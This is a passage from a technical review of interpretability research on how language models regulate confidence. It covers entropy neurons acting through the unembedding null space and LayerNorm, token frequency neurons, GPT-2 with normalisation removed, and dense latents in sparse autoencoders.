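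The density of a position neuron depends on the length of the text. A neuron that is active only on the first 100 tokens has a density of about 5% in the 2,048-token texts that Voita and colleagues used and about 20% in the 512-token texts of the GPT-2 study. If dense means active on more than 10% of tokens, this neuron counts as dense only in the GPT-2 study.

There is less evidence that entropy neurons, which adjust the model's confidence, recur across models or are dense. Gurnee and colleagues found one in GPT-2 medium by its unusually large weights and almost absent direct effect on the logits, then found a similar one in GPT-2 small. This suggests that the role recurs, but they didn't use correlations between seeds or activation frequencies in the search, so entropy neurons could be inactive on most tokens.

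## How do entropy neurons change a model's confidence?

In several models, a few neurons in the last MLP have very large output weights but barely change the logits. A neuron in this layer can affect the output only through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, so large output weights should raise some logits and lower others. Training also usually includes weight decay, which pushes every weight towards zero, so weights this large should have shrunk if they were useless.

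### From "regularization neurons" to entropy neurons

Katz and Belinkov (*VISIT*, 2023) found such neurons while tracing how GPT-2 medium completes 100 factual prompts, such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons was among the layer's 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors. Katz and Belinkov passed the vectors through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, as if each were the final state of the stream. The resulting distributions over tokens were closer to uniform than for a typical neuron. They named these neurons regularization neurons and suggested that they add something like a constant bias to the stream, but ran no interventions to test this.

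Gurnee and colleagues found a similar neuron when they ranked the neurons of a retrained GPT-2 medium by the size of their weights. Most of the top-ranked neurons respond to the start-of-text token. Neuron 945 in the last layer ranked fifteenth, but its effect on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than that of any other neuron in the model.

Researchers fixed an entropy neuron's activation at a series of values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher activation greatly increased the number by which the final LayerNorm divides the residual stream. This made the model's prediction more spread out but hardly changed the rank of the correct next token. The effect on the loss depended on whether the model had been too confident or not confident enough.

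Neuron 2882, one layer earlier, writes in almost the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886). Raising its activation reduced LayerNorm's divisor and made the prediction more confident. The retrained GPT-2 small contains a more striking pair of opposed neurons. But Gurnee and colleagues also found cases in which raising neuron 945's activation lowered the entropy, and concluded that the mechanism might be more complicated.

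### How extra length lowers confidence

Singular value decomposition shows which parts of the stream the unembedding matrix W responds to. It writes the matrix as

W = Σ_i σ_i a_i v_iᵀ

Here the v_i are perpendicular unit vectors in the stream, and each a_i is a unit-length pattern of changes across the logits. Moving the stream by one unit along v_i changes the logits by σ_i a_i, so the singular value σ_i measures how strongly the matrix amplifies that direction. The directions with singular values near zero form the effective null space.

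Let x be the final stream vector after LayerNorm has subtracted its mean. Split it into a part r that the unembedding matrix reads and a perpendicular part n in the effective null space. LayerNorm divides x by the standard deviation of its entries, which is |x|/√d for a vector with d entries. If W absorbs LayerNorm's learned gains, and the small constant ε and the biases are left out, the logits are

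√d W(r + n) / √(|r|² + |n|²) ≈ √d Wr / √(|r|² + |n|²)

The null part disappears from the numerator because Wn is almost zero, but its length still counts in the denominator. Compared with a stream that has no null part, every logit is multiplied by

|r| / √(|r|² + |n|²)

This has the same effect as dividing all logits by a temperature T, a common way to make a model's output more random. Here T = √(1 + |n|²/|r|²).

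For example, three tokens might have logits 4, 2 and 0, and r might have length 3. If a neuron adds a null part of length 4, the total length becomes 5 and the factor is 3/5. The logits become 2.4, 1.2 and 0, which has the same effect as a temperature of 5/3. The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.75 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), and the tokens' ranking stays the same.

Whether this helps depends on which token comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

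| Correct token | Probability before | Probability after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.22 | 2.14 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.07 | 4.14 | 2.73 |

The neuron slightly raises the loss on a correct guess and greatly lowers the loss on a wrong one. If the original probabilities were accurate, the expected loss would rise from 0.44 to 0.51, so the change lowers the expected loss only when the model is overconfident. This matches the mixed effects on the loss that Gurnee and colleagues observed.

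The ranking is only approximately preserved in GPT-2. LayerNorm adds its learned bias b after dividing by the scale, so the logits contain a fixed part, Wb, that doesn't shrink with the rest. If the null part grew long enough, this fixed part would determine the prediction. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, has no such bias.

### Why direction matters

Length is never negative, so it may seem odd that a neuron could raise the model's confidence by adding a vector to the null space. It can do so if the stream already has something there to cancel. When a neuron with output vector w has activation a, the squared length of the null part becomes

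|n + aw|² = |n|² + 2a(n · w) + a²|w|²

taking w to lie entirely in the null space. If n is zero, the neuron can only add length, whichever way w points. If n and w point in opposite directions, a small activation shortens the null part and a large one overshoots and lengthens it again.

If the residual stream has a visible part of length 3 and no null part, adding a null vector of length 1 shrinks the logits by about 5%. If the stream already has a null part of length 4, adding a vector of length 1 in the same direction shrinks them by 14%, and adding one in the opposite direction enlarges them by 18%. An existing null part therefore makes the neurons more effective and lets them either raise or lower confidence.

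Neuron 2882 reduced LayerNorm's divisor, so the residual stream must already have had a component for it to cancel. Cancellation may also explain the puzzling cases where neuron 945 lowered the entropy. Scaling all logits down by a common factor never lowers the entropy, but the neuron could scale them up on tokens where the stream's existing null-space component, n, pointed away from the neuron's output vector, w. Measuring n · w on those tokens would test this explanation.

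### How researchers identify entropy neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for last-layer neurons that combine large output weights with a low value of

LogitVar(w) = Var_t [ (u_t · w) / (|u_t| |w|) ]

where u_t is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the token's row and the neuron's output vector, and the variance runs over the whole vocabulary. A neuron that raises every logit by roughly the same amount also scores low, which is reasonable because the softmax ignores a shift that all logits share. In GPT-2 small, a handful of neurons stand apart from the rest on this test, and six of them became the main examples.

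A second measure uses the null space directly. It is the fraction of the output vector's length that lies in the bottom k singular directions:

ρ = |V₀ᵀw| / |w|

The columns of V₀ are those k directions. Stolfo and colleagues used k = 12 for GPT-2 small and k = 40, about 1% of the dimensions, for LLaMA2 7B. A random vector would have a ρ of about 0.13 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in LLaMA2 7B. Because ρ compares lengths, even a neuron with ρ = 0.9 has a component outside the null space that is 44% as long as its whole output vector.

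Later studies use variants of these criteria. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), which examines conflicts between what a model has memorised and what its prompt states, selects neurons using both LogitVar and ρ. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) takes the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and keeps the ten with the lowest LogitVar. This rule returns ten neurons from any model, so the count is not evidence that the model has entropy neurons. The selected neurons largely overlap between base models and their post-trained versions, and the paper concludes that these neurons cannot explain why the two differ in confidence.

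### Testing the route through normalisation

The derivation requires a space that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, and GPT-2 small has one. Stolfo and colleagues found that the matrix's singular values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768. All six entropy neurons write almost entirely into the dozen or so directions after this drop. This is surprising, because the matrix could have used those directions to help distinguish the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

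GPT-2 also takes its token vectors from this matrix, and those vectors have only small components along the position directions, so the null space might overlap with those directions. Stolfo and colleagues did not test for this overlap, and they rescaled and centred the matrix before analysing it.

To test whether the neurons really act through normalisation, they replaced one neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss in two ways. The total effect lets LayerNorm respond to the altered stream. The direct effect keeps LayerNorm's divisor at its original value, so the neuron can act only through the logits:

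total effect = average of |L(x) − L(x′)|

direct effect = average of |L(x) − L(x′, with the divisor from x)|

Here x′ is the final stream vector after the replacement and L is the loss. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the six entropy neurons, freezing the divisor removed much of the effect, and for some it left only a small fraction.

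Stolfo and colleagues summarise the result as 1 − direct/total, a measure of how much of the effect depends on normalisation. It isn't a strict share of the total, because the direct effect and the effect through normalisation can oppose each other. If a neuron raises the loss on a token by 0.03 directly and lowers it by 0.05 through normalisation, the total effect is 0.02 in magnitude and the formula gives −0.5. A high value is still good evidence for the mechanism, since little of the effect remains when the normalisation divisor cannot change.

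The same pattern appears in other model families, but its strength varies. The fraction is about 80% for the entropy neurons of GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. In LLaMA2 7B, replacing these neurons' activations changed the entropy considerably but rarely changed the model's top-ranked token. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) adds further support, reporting that the neurons lose their effect in a version of GPT-2 medium without LayerNorm.

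Dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training, may be one reason for the differences. It encourages models to store information redundantly, and Stolfo and colleagues expected this to leave some directions of the unembedding matrix almost unused. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values overall, and the gap was largest among the smallest ten or so. This supports a link between dropout and the null space, but the comparison did not measure whether the version with dropout had more or stronger entropy neurons.

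### What else uses the null space?

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, had already studied the smallest singular values of the unembedding matrix in three LLaMA2 models. The matrix has one very large singular value, and the rest decline gradually until a steeper drop at the very end. Cancedda called the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark", by analogy with dark matter, because the usual method of reading the residual stream through the unembedding matrix would miss them.

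The study began with the hypothesis that a model could store global, non-sparse features in these directions, where they would interfere little with the next prediction. This resembles the interference argument for giving dense features their own dimensions. Some MLPs and attention heads write mainly into the dark directions, and removing those directions from the residual stream raised the loss, especially after the early layers.

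But the attention sink at the first token caused the sharp rise in loss. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 3 gives the first token a very long and almost entirely dark vector, which stays there until the model removes it in the last few layers. When Cancedda swapped dark components between texts but left the first token unchanged, the sharp rise in loss disappeared. Filtering only the first token's vector brought it back. Removing a quarter of the model's other directions after layer 12, with the dark directions intact, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

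The attention sink and the entropy neurons can share the null space because they use it at different tokens and layers. The sink uses it at the first token through most of the network, while last-layer entropy neurons can write to it at every token, just before the prediction. Cancedda's results therefore don't rule out global features in the dark directions at the end of the network. Confidence is one such feature, and entropy neurons write it there, as the original hypothesis would predict.

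### How empty is the null space?

Although these directions are called "null", they can directly affect the prediction. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, shows this for the bottom 5% of directions in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Xu replaced the part of the final stream vector in these directions with its average over other texts, holding the normalisation divisor fixed. The logits moved less than under random changes of the same length, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much. The most probable token changed in 25% to 48% of the 1,024 test texts, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes.

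Both results can hold because the usual measure of logit change counts every token in the vocabulary equally. Xu gives the example of a sentence about pouring milk, where "cup" and "glass" are both likely next words. A small change in the difference between their logits can reverse the prediction, while the same change between two implausible tokens has no effect on it. The bottom directions account for a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates, even though the vocabulary as a whole varies little along them. When one text's second-choice token was another's top choice, giving the first text the other's bottom component shifted the odds towards that token in most models.

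The effect is uneven across texts. In a typical text, the bottom directions raised the loss no more than random directions did. Most of the total excess came from the 10% of texts with the largest excess.

LogitVar has the weakness that Xu describes, since it also weights all tokens equally. A neuron with a low score could still determine which of two leading candidates ranks higher. The test with a frozen divisor avoids this problem because it measures the loss. Its results may even reflect the direct effect that Xu found, since in Pythia, which appears in both studies, more than half of the entropy neurons' effect remains when the divisor is frozen.

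Xu's result does not overturn the account of GPT-2 small. The study did not include GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, the bottom 5% would contain 38 directions, about three times as many as the near-zero group that the entropy neurons use. Xu also replaced the residual stream's entire component in the bottom directions, while an entropy neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector. If a direction's singular value is close enough to zero, no realistic change along it can move any logit much, whichever tokens are likely.

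### Token frequency neurons

When a model has little information about the next token, it can base its prediction on how common each token is in general. In Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that the higher the entropy of a prediction, the closer it tends to be to the overall token frequencies in the Pile, the model's training data. They then looked for neurons that directly control how close the prediction is to those frequencies.

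They represented token frequency as a direction v in the space of logits. Its entry for each token is the logarithm of the token's frequency, minus the average of these logarithms over the vocabulary. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average, as before, and then restored the component of the logits along v to its original value:

l̃ = l′ + ((l · v − l′ · v) / |v|²) v

Here l contains the original logits and l′ contains the logits after the replacement. If restoring this component removes much of the neuron's effect, the neuron works largely by making common tokens more or less likely relative to rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues call these token frequency neurons and find several in the last layer of Pythia-410M.

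These neurons act directly on the logits, so they can change the ranking of tokens. Suppose three tokens, ordered from common to rare, have logits 4, 2 and 0, and the frequency direction is (1, 0, −1). Subtracting 1.5 times this direction gives 2.5, 2 and 1.5, which makes the prediction much less confident but keeps the order. Subtracting 2.5 times the direction gives 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which reverses the order. Apart from the effect of LayerNorm's bias, an entropy neuron acting only through normalisation could flatten the original logits but never reverse their order.

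Higher activation of neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M moves the prediction closer to the overall token frequencies and makes it less confident, even though the neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings the prediction closer to the true frequencies.

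Token frequency neurons also appear in Pythia-1B and GPT-2 small. In Pythia-1B, they change the distance between the model's predictions and the overall token frequencies about as much as entropy neurons do. In GPT-2 small, entropy neurons have a much larger effect on that distance than token frequency neurons do, even though they don't target token frequency.

Token frequency neurons and entropy neurons may use opposite ends of the unembedding matrix's singular value spectrum. Cancedda found that the direction with the largest singular value in LLaMA2 closely follows token frequency. A neuron writing along a direction like this could use small weights to shift the balance between common and rare tokens, whereas an entropy neuron needs large weights because it works by adding length to the residual stream. Stolfo and colleagues did not look for token frequency neurons in LLaMA2, so this connection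 is a conjecture.

### Are entropy neurons always active?

Katz and Belinkov describe their regularization neurons as always active, which would make them extremely dense. But they measured whether a neuron ranked among the most active in its layer on 100 short factual prompts, not whether its activation was above zero on ordinary text. They also studied OpenAI's GPT-2 medium, while neuron 945 belongs to a retrained copy. Stolfo and colleagues treat the neurons from the two discoveries as one class because both groups have large weights and little effect on the logits.

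If the neurons are the same, their activations must vary from token to token, so they cannot be adding a constant. Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations with their averages and found substantial effects. Replacing a constant activation with its average would have no effect.

A neuron's activation can vary even if the neuron is active on every token, and the published averages don't show whether entropy neurons are always active. Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, one of the strongest entropy neurons, has an average activation of about 9 in the second half of repeated text. Its activation could be 9 on every token, or 18 on half of them and 0 on the rest. A last-layer neuron that never switched off would be unusual, since GPT-2's most frequently active neurons are mostly in its early layers.

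An entropy neuron's output direction is better described as "always active" than the neuron itself. On every token, the final stream vector has some component along that direction, even if it is zero, and LayerNorm includes it in the vector's length. The component can also come from earlier layers or other neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may maintain one or more global directions for uncertainty. Two opposed neurons could control such a direction, one active when confidence should fall and the other when it should rise, without either having to be active on most tokens.

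Two measurements on ordinary text would separate these possibilities. The share of tokens on which each neuron's activation exceeds zero would show whether the neuron is dense. The spread of the stream's component along the neuron's output direction would show how much the underlying variable changes. An autoencoder trained on the final stream receives that component as part of its input, but not the neuron's activation, so it could contain a dense latent for confidence even if every entropy neuron were sparse.

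## When do models use entropy neurons, and do they need them?

An entropy neuron is useful only if it is more active on some tokens than on others. If it lowered confidence equally everywhere, training could get much the same result by shrinking the unembedding matrix. Stolfo and colleagues studied when these neurons activate in GPT-2 small, focusing on neuron 2378 in the last layer.

### A hedge against confident mistakes

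They clipped this neuron's activation on ordinary web text, capping it at its average value, and compared the loss on each token with and without clipping.

The neuron's normal activity slightly raised the loss on tokens that GPT-2 predicted correctly, but it prevented very high losses where the model was confident and wrong. In one passage, GPT-2 confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", but the text continued differently. The neuron was active enough to limit the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same trade-off.

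### Repeated text

Repetition in a text can justify a confident prediction. If a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and later contains another "Mr.", attention heads called induction heads attend from the second "Mr." to "Smith" and make "Smith" more likely as the next token. They continue a pattern of the form A B … A with B, whatever A and B are. The copy can be wrong, because the second "Mr." may introduce someone else.

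Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The model's loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially, and the entropy neurons as a group changed more than the other neurons in the last layer. The researchers then clipped individual neurons to their average activation from the first copy. Clipping neuron 2378 cut the entropy by up to 70%. Clipping neurons 584 and 2123 raised it slightly, so those two make the model more confident in this setting.

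A 70% cut in entropy is small in absolute terms here, because the entropy is already low in the second copy. For example, suppose only two tokens are plausible and the likelier one has a probability of 97%. The entropy is then 0.135 nats. Raising the probability to 99.3% cuts the entropy by about 70%. The loss falls by 0.02 if the likelier token is correct and rises by 1.5 if it isn't. Keeping the probability at 97% therefore gives a lower average loss if copying fails more than about 1.6% of the time.

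Copying never fails in an exact repetition of 100 tokens, so hedging there only makes the predictions worse. Natural text is a fairer test. In 1,000 web passages that contained a repeated sequence of six tokens, clipping neuron 2378 lowered the entropy by at most 20%. Neuron 2870 also raises entropy, but in long repetitions it is strongly active only on the first few repeated tokens, when there is the least evidence that the repetition will continue.

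Stolfo and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause this activity by forcing them to attend only to the first token, as such heads mostly do when they have nothing to copy. Disabling head 1 of layer 5 in this way reduced neuron 2378's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Disabling two more induction heads brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Disabling other heads in layers 5 and 6 made little difference.

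The neuron seems to respond to copying itself, whichever token is copied. Replacing the output of head 1 with its average over the second copies, which removes information about particular tokens, lowered the activation only from 9 to 8. But adding the induction heads' average outputs during the first copy did not raise the activation much, so this average signal isn't sufficient alone. For most of the entropy neurons, the signal also appears to pass through later components, including the MLPs in layers 8 to 10.

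### Answering questions from documents

A similar interaction occurs when models answer from documents in the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). Developers often treat high entropy as a sign that an answer may be false. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) argue that this sign is unreliable because copying a correct answer also activates entropy neurons.

On a conversational question-answering dataset, disabling the five strongest induction heads in three models typically made the entropy neurons less active, while disabling five random heads left their typical activity almost unchanged. Replacing the activations of 30 entropy neurons with their averages lowered the entropy of the answers, but doing the same to 50 random neurons had almost no effect. Disabling the induction heads still raised the entropy overall, so the entropy neurons offset only part of the confidence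 that copying adds.

Kuleshova and colleagues built a detector of false answers that multiplies entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. On one question-answering dataset with Llama-2-7B, the detector scored 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the highest entropy in the answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This improvement is weak evidence that entropy neurons had caused the problem, because the measure of inactive heads alone scored between 0.67 and 0.73 in four settings.

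### Prompts that contradict what a model has memorised

If entropy neurons restrain copying, removing them might make a model copy from its prompt more often. *Context Copying Modulation* tests this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can repeat "Italy" from the prompt, give "France" from memory, or answer something else. For each fact, the researchers chose three false answers to which the model assigned very low probability, so that it could not have learned them in training.

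The researchers used LogitVar and ρ to select 12 of the 8,192 last-layer neurons in Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Unlike Stolfo and colleagues, they did not require large output weights, because the neurons that met these two criteria in Llama-3-8B had smaller output weights than most.

The researchers replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average over all the prompts and counted how often the type of answer changed. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of the same number of neurons. The table gives the control average in brackets.

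| Model | Answers that changed type | Percentile among random sets | From another answer to the prompt's | From memory to the prompt's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 98 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99 | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |

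Entropy neurons usually have a larger effect than random neurons, but at least 99% of answers keep their type. In four of the five models, the clearest change is from an answer that matches neither memory nor the prompt to the answer in the prompt. Only Mistral-7B shows a clear shift from memory to the prompt, and in three models that shift is rarer than with random neurons. The results therefore give more support to the claim that entropy neurons reduce copying than to the claim that they shift answers towards memory and away from the prompt.

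The boundary between the categories is also imprecise. Llama-3-8B's recorded memory for the capital of Harney County was "Oregon". When the prompt placed the capital in Taiwan, the model answered "Burns", the county seat, and the scoring counted this as neither memory nor prompt. Some changes classified as shifts from "another answer" may therefore be shifts from memory.

The design makes large effects unlikely for two reasons. First, the models always gave their top-ranked token, so a neuron that acted only through normalisation would score close to zero. Most of the changes probably come from small direct effects on the logits, which can change the top-ranked token when the leading logits are close, as Xu showed for the smallest singular directions. Second, every prompt contains a repetition, so the average activation over these prompts already includes the neurons' usual response to copying.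 Replacing the neurons' activations with this average leaves that response largely in place.

More extreme interventions had much larger effects in some models. Setting the neurons three standard deviations above their averages, or to their highest observed values if those were lower, changed the type of 99.5% of Llama-3-8B's answers. But holding several neurons that high on every prompt mainly shows how strongly they can disturb the model, and gives little evidence of their normal role.

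### GPT-2 without normalisation

Removing normalisation tests more directly whether models need this mechanism. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* does this in all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing LayerNorm's divisor, which varies from token to token, with a constant equal to its average. The rest of the operation is linear, so it can stay.

Making this change everywhere at once ruins the model. The researchers instead removed one normalisation step at a time and fine-tuned the model on web text between removals. They removed the final step, just before the unembedding matrix, last. They also added a penalty that encouraged the final residual stream vectors to have similar lengths on all tokens. For GPT-2 small, the process took 300 training steps, or about 157 million tokens.

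Fine-tuning alone improves predictions on this kind of text, so the fair comparison is with a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation. The table gives the average loss on web text and on a filtered version of the Pile:

| GPT-2 size | Web text, control | Web text, no normalisation | Pile, original model | Pile, control | Pile, no normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
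| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Models without normalisation perform worse than the control by 0.01 to 0.07. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, which suggests that normalisation gives a small but lasting benefit.

A rare failure doesn't show up in these averages. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalisation had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, but the median loss was almost the same. Three passages out of 10,000 caused the difference. They contained control characters or combinations of tokens that the fine-tuning text lacked, and the loss on single tokens reached the millions. Final normalisation makes such losses impossible because it fixes the length of the vector that is multiplied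 by the unembedding matrix, which limits how far apart two logits can be. Without it, an unfamiliar input can produce a vector of almost any length, so the model's confidence is almost unlimited.

### What happens to the entropy neurons

The same three neurons were the leading entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 medium, the control and the version without normalisation. Replacing all three neurons' activations with their averages lowered the original model's entropy by over 3% but changed its loss by only 0.1%. The effects were smaller in the control, and neither measure changed in the version without normalisation.

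The neurons kept their large weights in that version, and the unembedding matrix kept a very similar null space. This is strong evidence that the neurons act through the changing divisor, and it suggests that their direct effect on GPT-2's logits is negligible. But the penalty on uneven vector lengths may instead have trained the model to keep these neurons' activations nearly constant, in which case replacing them with their averages would do nothing anyway. Measuring how much the activations still vary would show whether this happened.

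The neurons can affect individual predictions even when the average loss changes by only 0.1%. Making a model less confident raises the loss slightly on many tokens and lowers it a lot on a few, and these changes can nearly cancel in the average.

GPT-2 medium became more confident without normalisation. Its average entropy fell about 12%, from 2.86 to 2.53. Its calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons should have this effect, but removing the top three from the original model lowers its entropy by only a little over 3%. Weaker entropy neurons may explain some of the remaining fall, and so may fine-tuning, which made GPT-2 XL more confident even when normalisation stayed in place.

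In GPT-2 small, the researchers tested whether missing entropy neurons fully explain why the version without normalisation predicts less well than the control model. When they removed the top three entropy neurons from the control model, its entropy fell to about 2.785, the same as in the version without normalisation, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. Matching the average entropy doesn't show that the models have the same fault, because one of them can still be confident on the wrong tokens. The researchers suggest that attention heads and MLPs also handle uncertainty less well when the length of their inputs is no longer fixed.

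GPT-2 XL does not fit the pattern. Removing its top three entropy neurons shifted its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. The version without normalisation was slightly less confident than the control, and its calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

The experiments show that GPT-2 small and medium use entropy neurons, but that similar models can predict almost as well without them. Every version needed retraining, so the experiments don't show that the original models could do without normalisation. All four models also learned to predict text with normalisation, so the experiments don't show how a model that never had it would regulate confidence.

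### An error in a common method

Removing normalisation also made it possible to check direct logit attribution, a standard way of measuring what a component contributes to a prediction. The method takes the vector that an attention head or neuron adds to the residual stream, divides it by the final normalisation's divisor and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The result is supposed to be the component's effect on each logit.

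The true direct effect of c is the difference between the logits with and without it. Removing c changes the length of the stream and therefore the divisor, which direct logit attribution treats as fixed. For example, if a head's output makes the stream 5% longer, removing it raises a logit of 10 by about 0.5, in addition to any change in that token's direction. Direct logit attribution misses this rescaling, which is the entire effect of an ideal entropy neuron.

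The researchers compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 passages. They divided the average size of the error by the average size of the true effect:

error = Σ |attribution − direct effect| / Σ |direct effect|

The error was 49% in the original model (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%) and 58% in the control. Without normalisation it was exactly zero, as it must be algebraically, because the difference between r/s and (r − c)/s is always c/s when the divisor s is constant.

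The 49% figure is an average over attention heads, so it doesn't give the error for any particular head or for MLP neurons. But it shows that changes in the divisor matter well beyond the few neurons that specialise in them. Attribution patching, another common approximation, uses the slope of the model's output to estimate the effect of swapping activations between two prompts. Removing normalisation did not make it more accurate, and its errors seem to come mainly from other nonlinear parts of the model.

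### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

There is little research on entropy neurons in models trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. In both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, nine of the ten neurons selected in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* were the same before and after instruction training, and their weights had barely changed. Training therefore probably did not rebuild the neurons, but they could still be active at different times, because a neuron with identical weights can behave differently if earlier layers send it different inputs.

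*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) studies the confidence that instruction-tuned models state in words. It traces inflated statements to a small set of components and finds that subtracting an "overconfidence" direction from those components' activations makes the statements more accurate. This result isn't direct evidence about entropy neurons, because a model can state that it is 90% sure whether its next-token probabilities are spread out or concentrated.

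The other study, *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), measures entropy layer by layer. In the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10. After reinforcement learning, it stayed above 5 nats until between layers 15 and 20. Reinforcement learning therefore changed entropy in layers well before the last one, where researchers have mostly looked for entropy neurons. Clipping those neurons during reasoning would show whether they still act as a hedge.

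## Are frequently active autoencoder latents real or artefacts of training?

Position and confidence have a value on every token, so one would expect a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream to contain some frequently active latents. Autoencoders do contain them, but researchers first treated them as a nuisance because they were hard to interpret and their number depended on the type of autoencoder. It was unclear whether these latents reflected something in the language model or only how researchers train autoencoders.

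### Some autoencoders have more of them than others

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared TopK, JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders, each with about 131,000 latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. A Gated autoencoder determines separately which latents are active and how strongly. The paper measured how often each latent was active over about ten million tokens.

The TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders consistently had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than the Gated ones. But the Gated autoencoders had about as many latents active on over 1% of tokens as the JumpReLU ones, and considerably more among the autoencoders with the most accurate reconstructions.

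Fewer than 0.06% of latents were dense in any of these autoencoders, which is at most 78 out of 131,072. But dense latents can be a much larger share of the latents active on a given token. If 78 latents are each active on 30% of tokens, they supply about 23 of the latents active on a typical token, in autoencoders whose L0 is below 100. Dense latents can also be a much larger share of a smaller dictionary. Sun and colleagues' figures for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B imply about 105 dense latents out of 16,384, or 0.6%.

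Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that the dense JumpReLU latents tended to be less interpretable than others, although they became more interpretable in sparser autoencoders and almost disappeared in the sparsest ones.

The comparison with Gated autoencoders suggests that dense latents are artefacts of training. In one common form, a Gated autoencoder computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU autoencoder, differing only in training loss. The JumpReLU loss adds a fixed penalty λ for every active latent (an L0 penalty), while the Gated loss adds a penalty that grows with the strength of activation (an L1 penalty). L0 therefore penalises a latent that is strongly active on most tokens relatively lightly. One of JumpReLU's developers guessed that switching to L1 would remove the dense latents, but the team had not checked.

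A training loss can also make an autoencoder miss real dense features in the model. JumpReLU autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately than Gated ones at the same L0, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that this advantage might depend on dense latents. Gated autoencoders may be close to the best reconstruction possible without dense latents. If so, dense latents capture some information about the activations more efficiently than sparser latents do.

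### A penalty on frequency

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to remove dense latents by changing the loss. Let p_i be the share of tokens on which latent i is active. Averaged over tokens, the L0 penalty is

λ Σ_i p_i

This depends only on the sum of the frequencies, so it doesn't matter whether one latent is active on half of all tokens or fifty latents are active on 1% each. The same is true of TopK autoencoders, because they fix only the number of latents active at once.

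The researchers added a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

λ Σ_i (p_i + p_i² / p₀)

The constant p₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes as large as the original one. Latents much rarer than p₀ cost about the same as before, while latents much more frequent than p₀ cost far more. With p₀ = 0.1, the costs of covering half of all tokens are:

| Latents used | Cost with the L0 penalty | Cost with the added term |
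|---|---|---|
| One, active on 50% of tokens | 0.50λ | 3.00λ |
| Five, each active on 10% | 0.50λ | 1.00λ |
| Fifty, each active on 1% | 0.50λ | 0.55λ |

A penalty term in p_i² alone would be simpler, but it would barely penalise rare latents and would push all latents towards the same frequency. Keeping the original term leaves the distribution of the rarer latents nearly unchanged.

The researchers tested the penalty on autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The penalty suppressed the dense latents and had little effect on the rest of the frequency distribution. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU loss but still compared well with TopK and Gated autoencoders.

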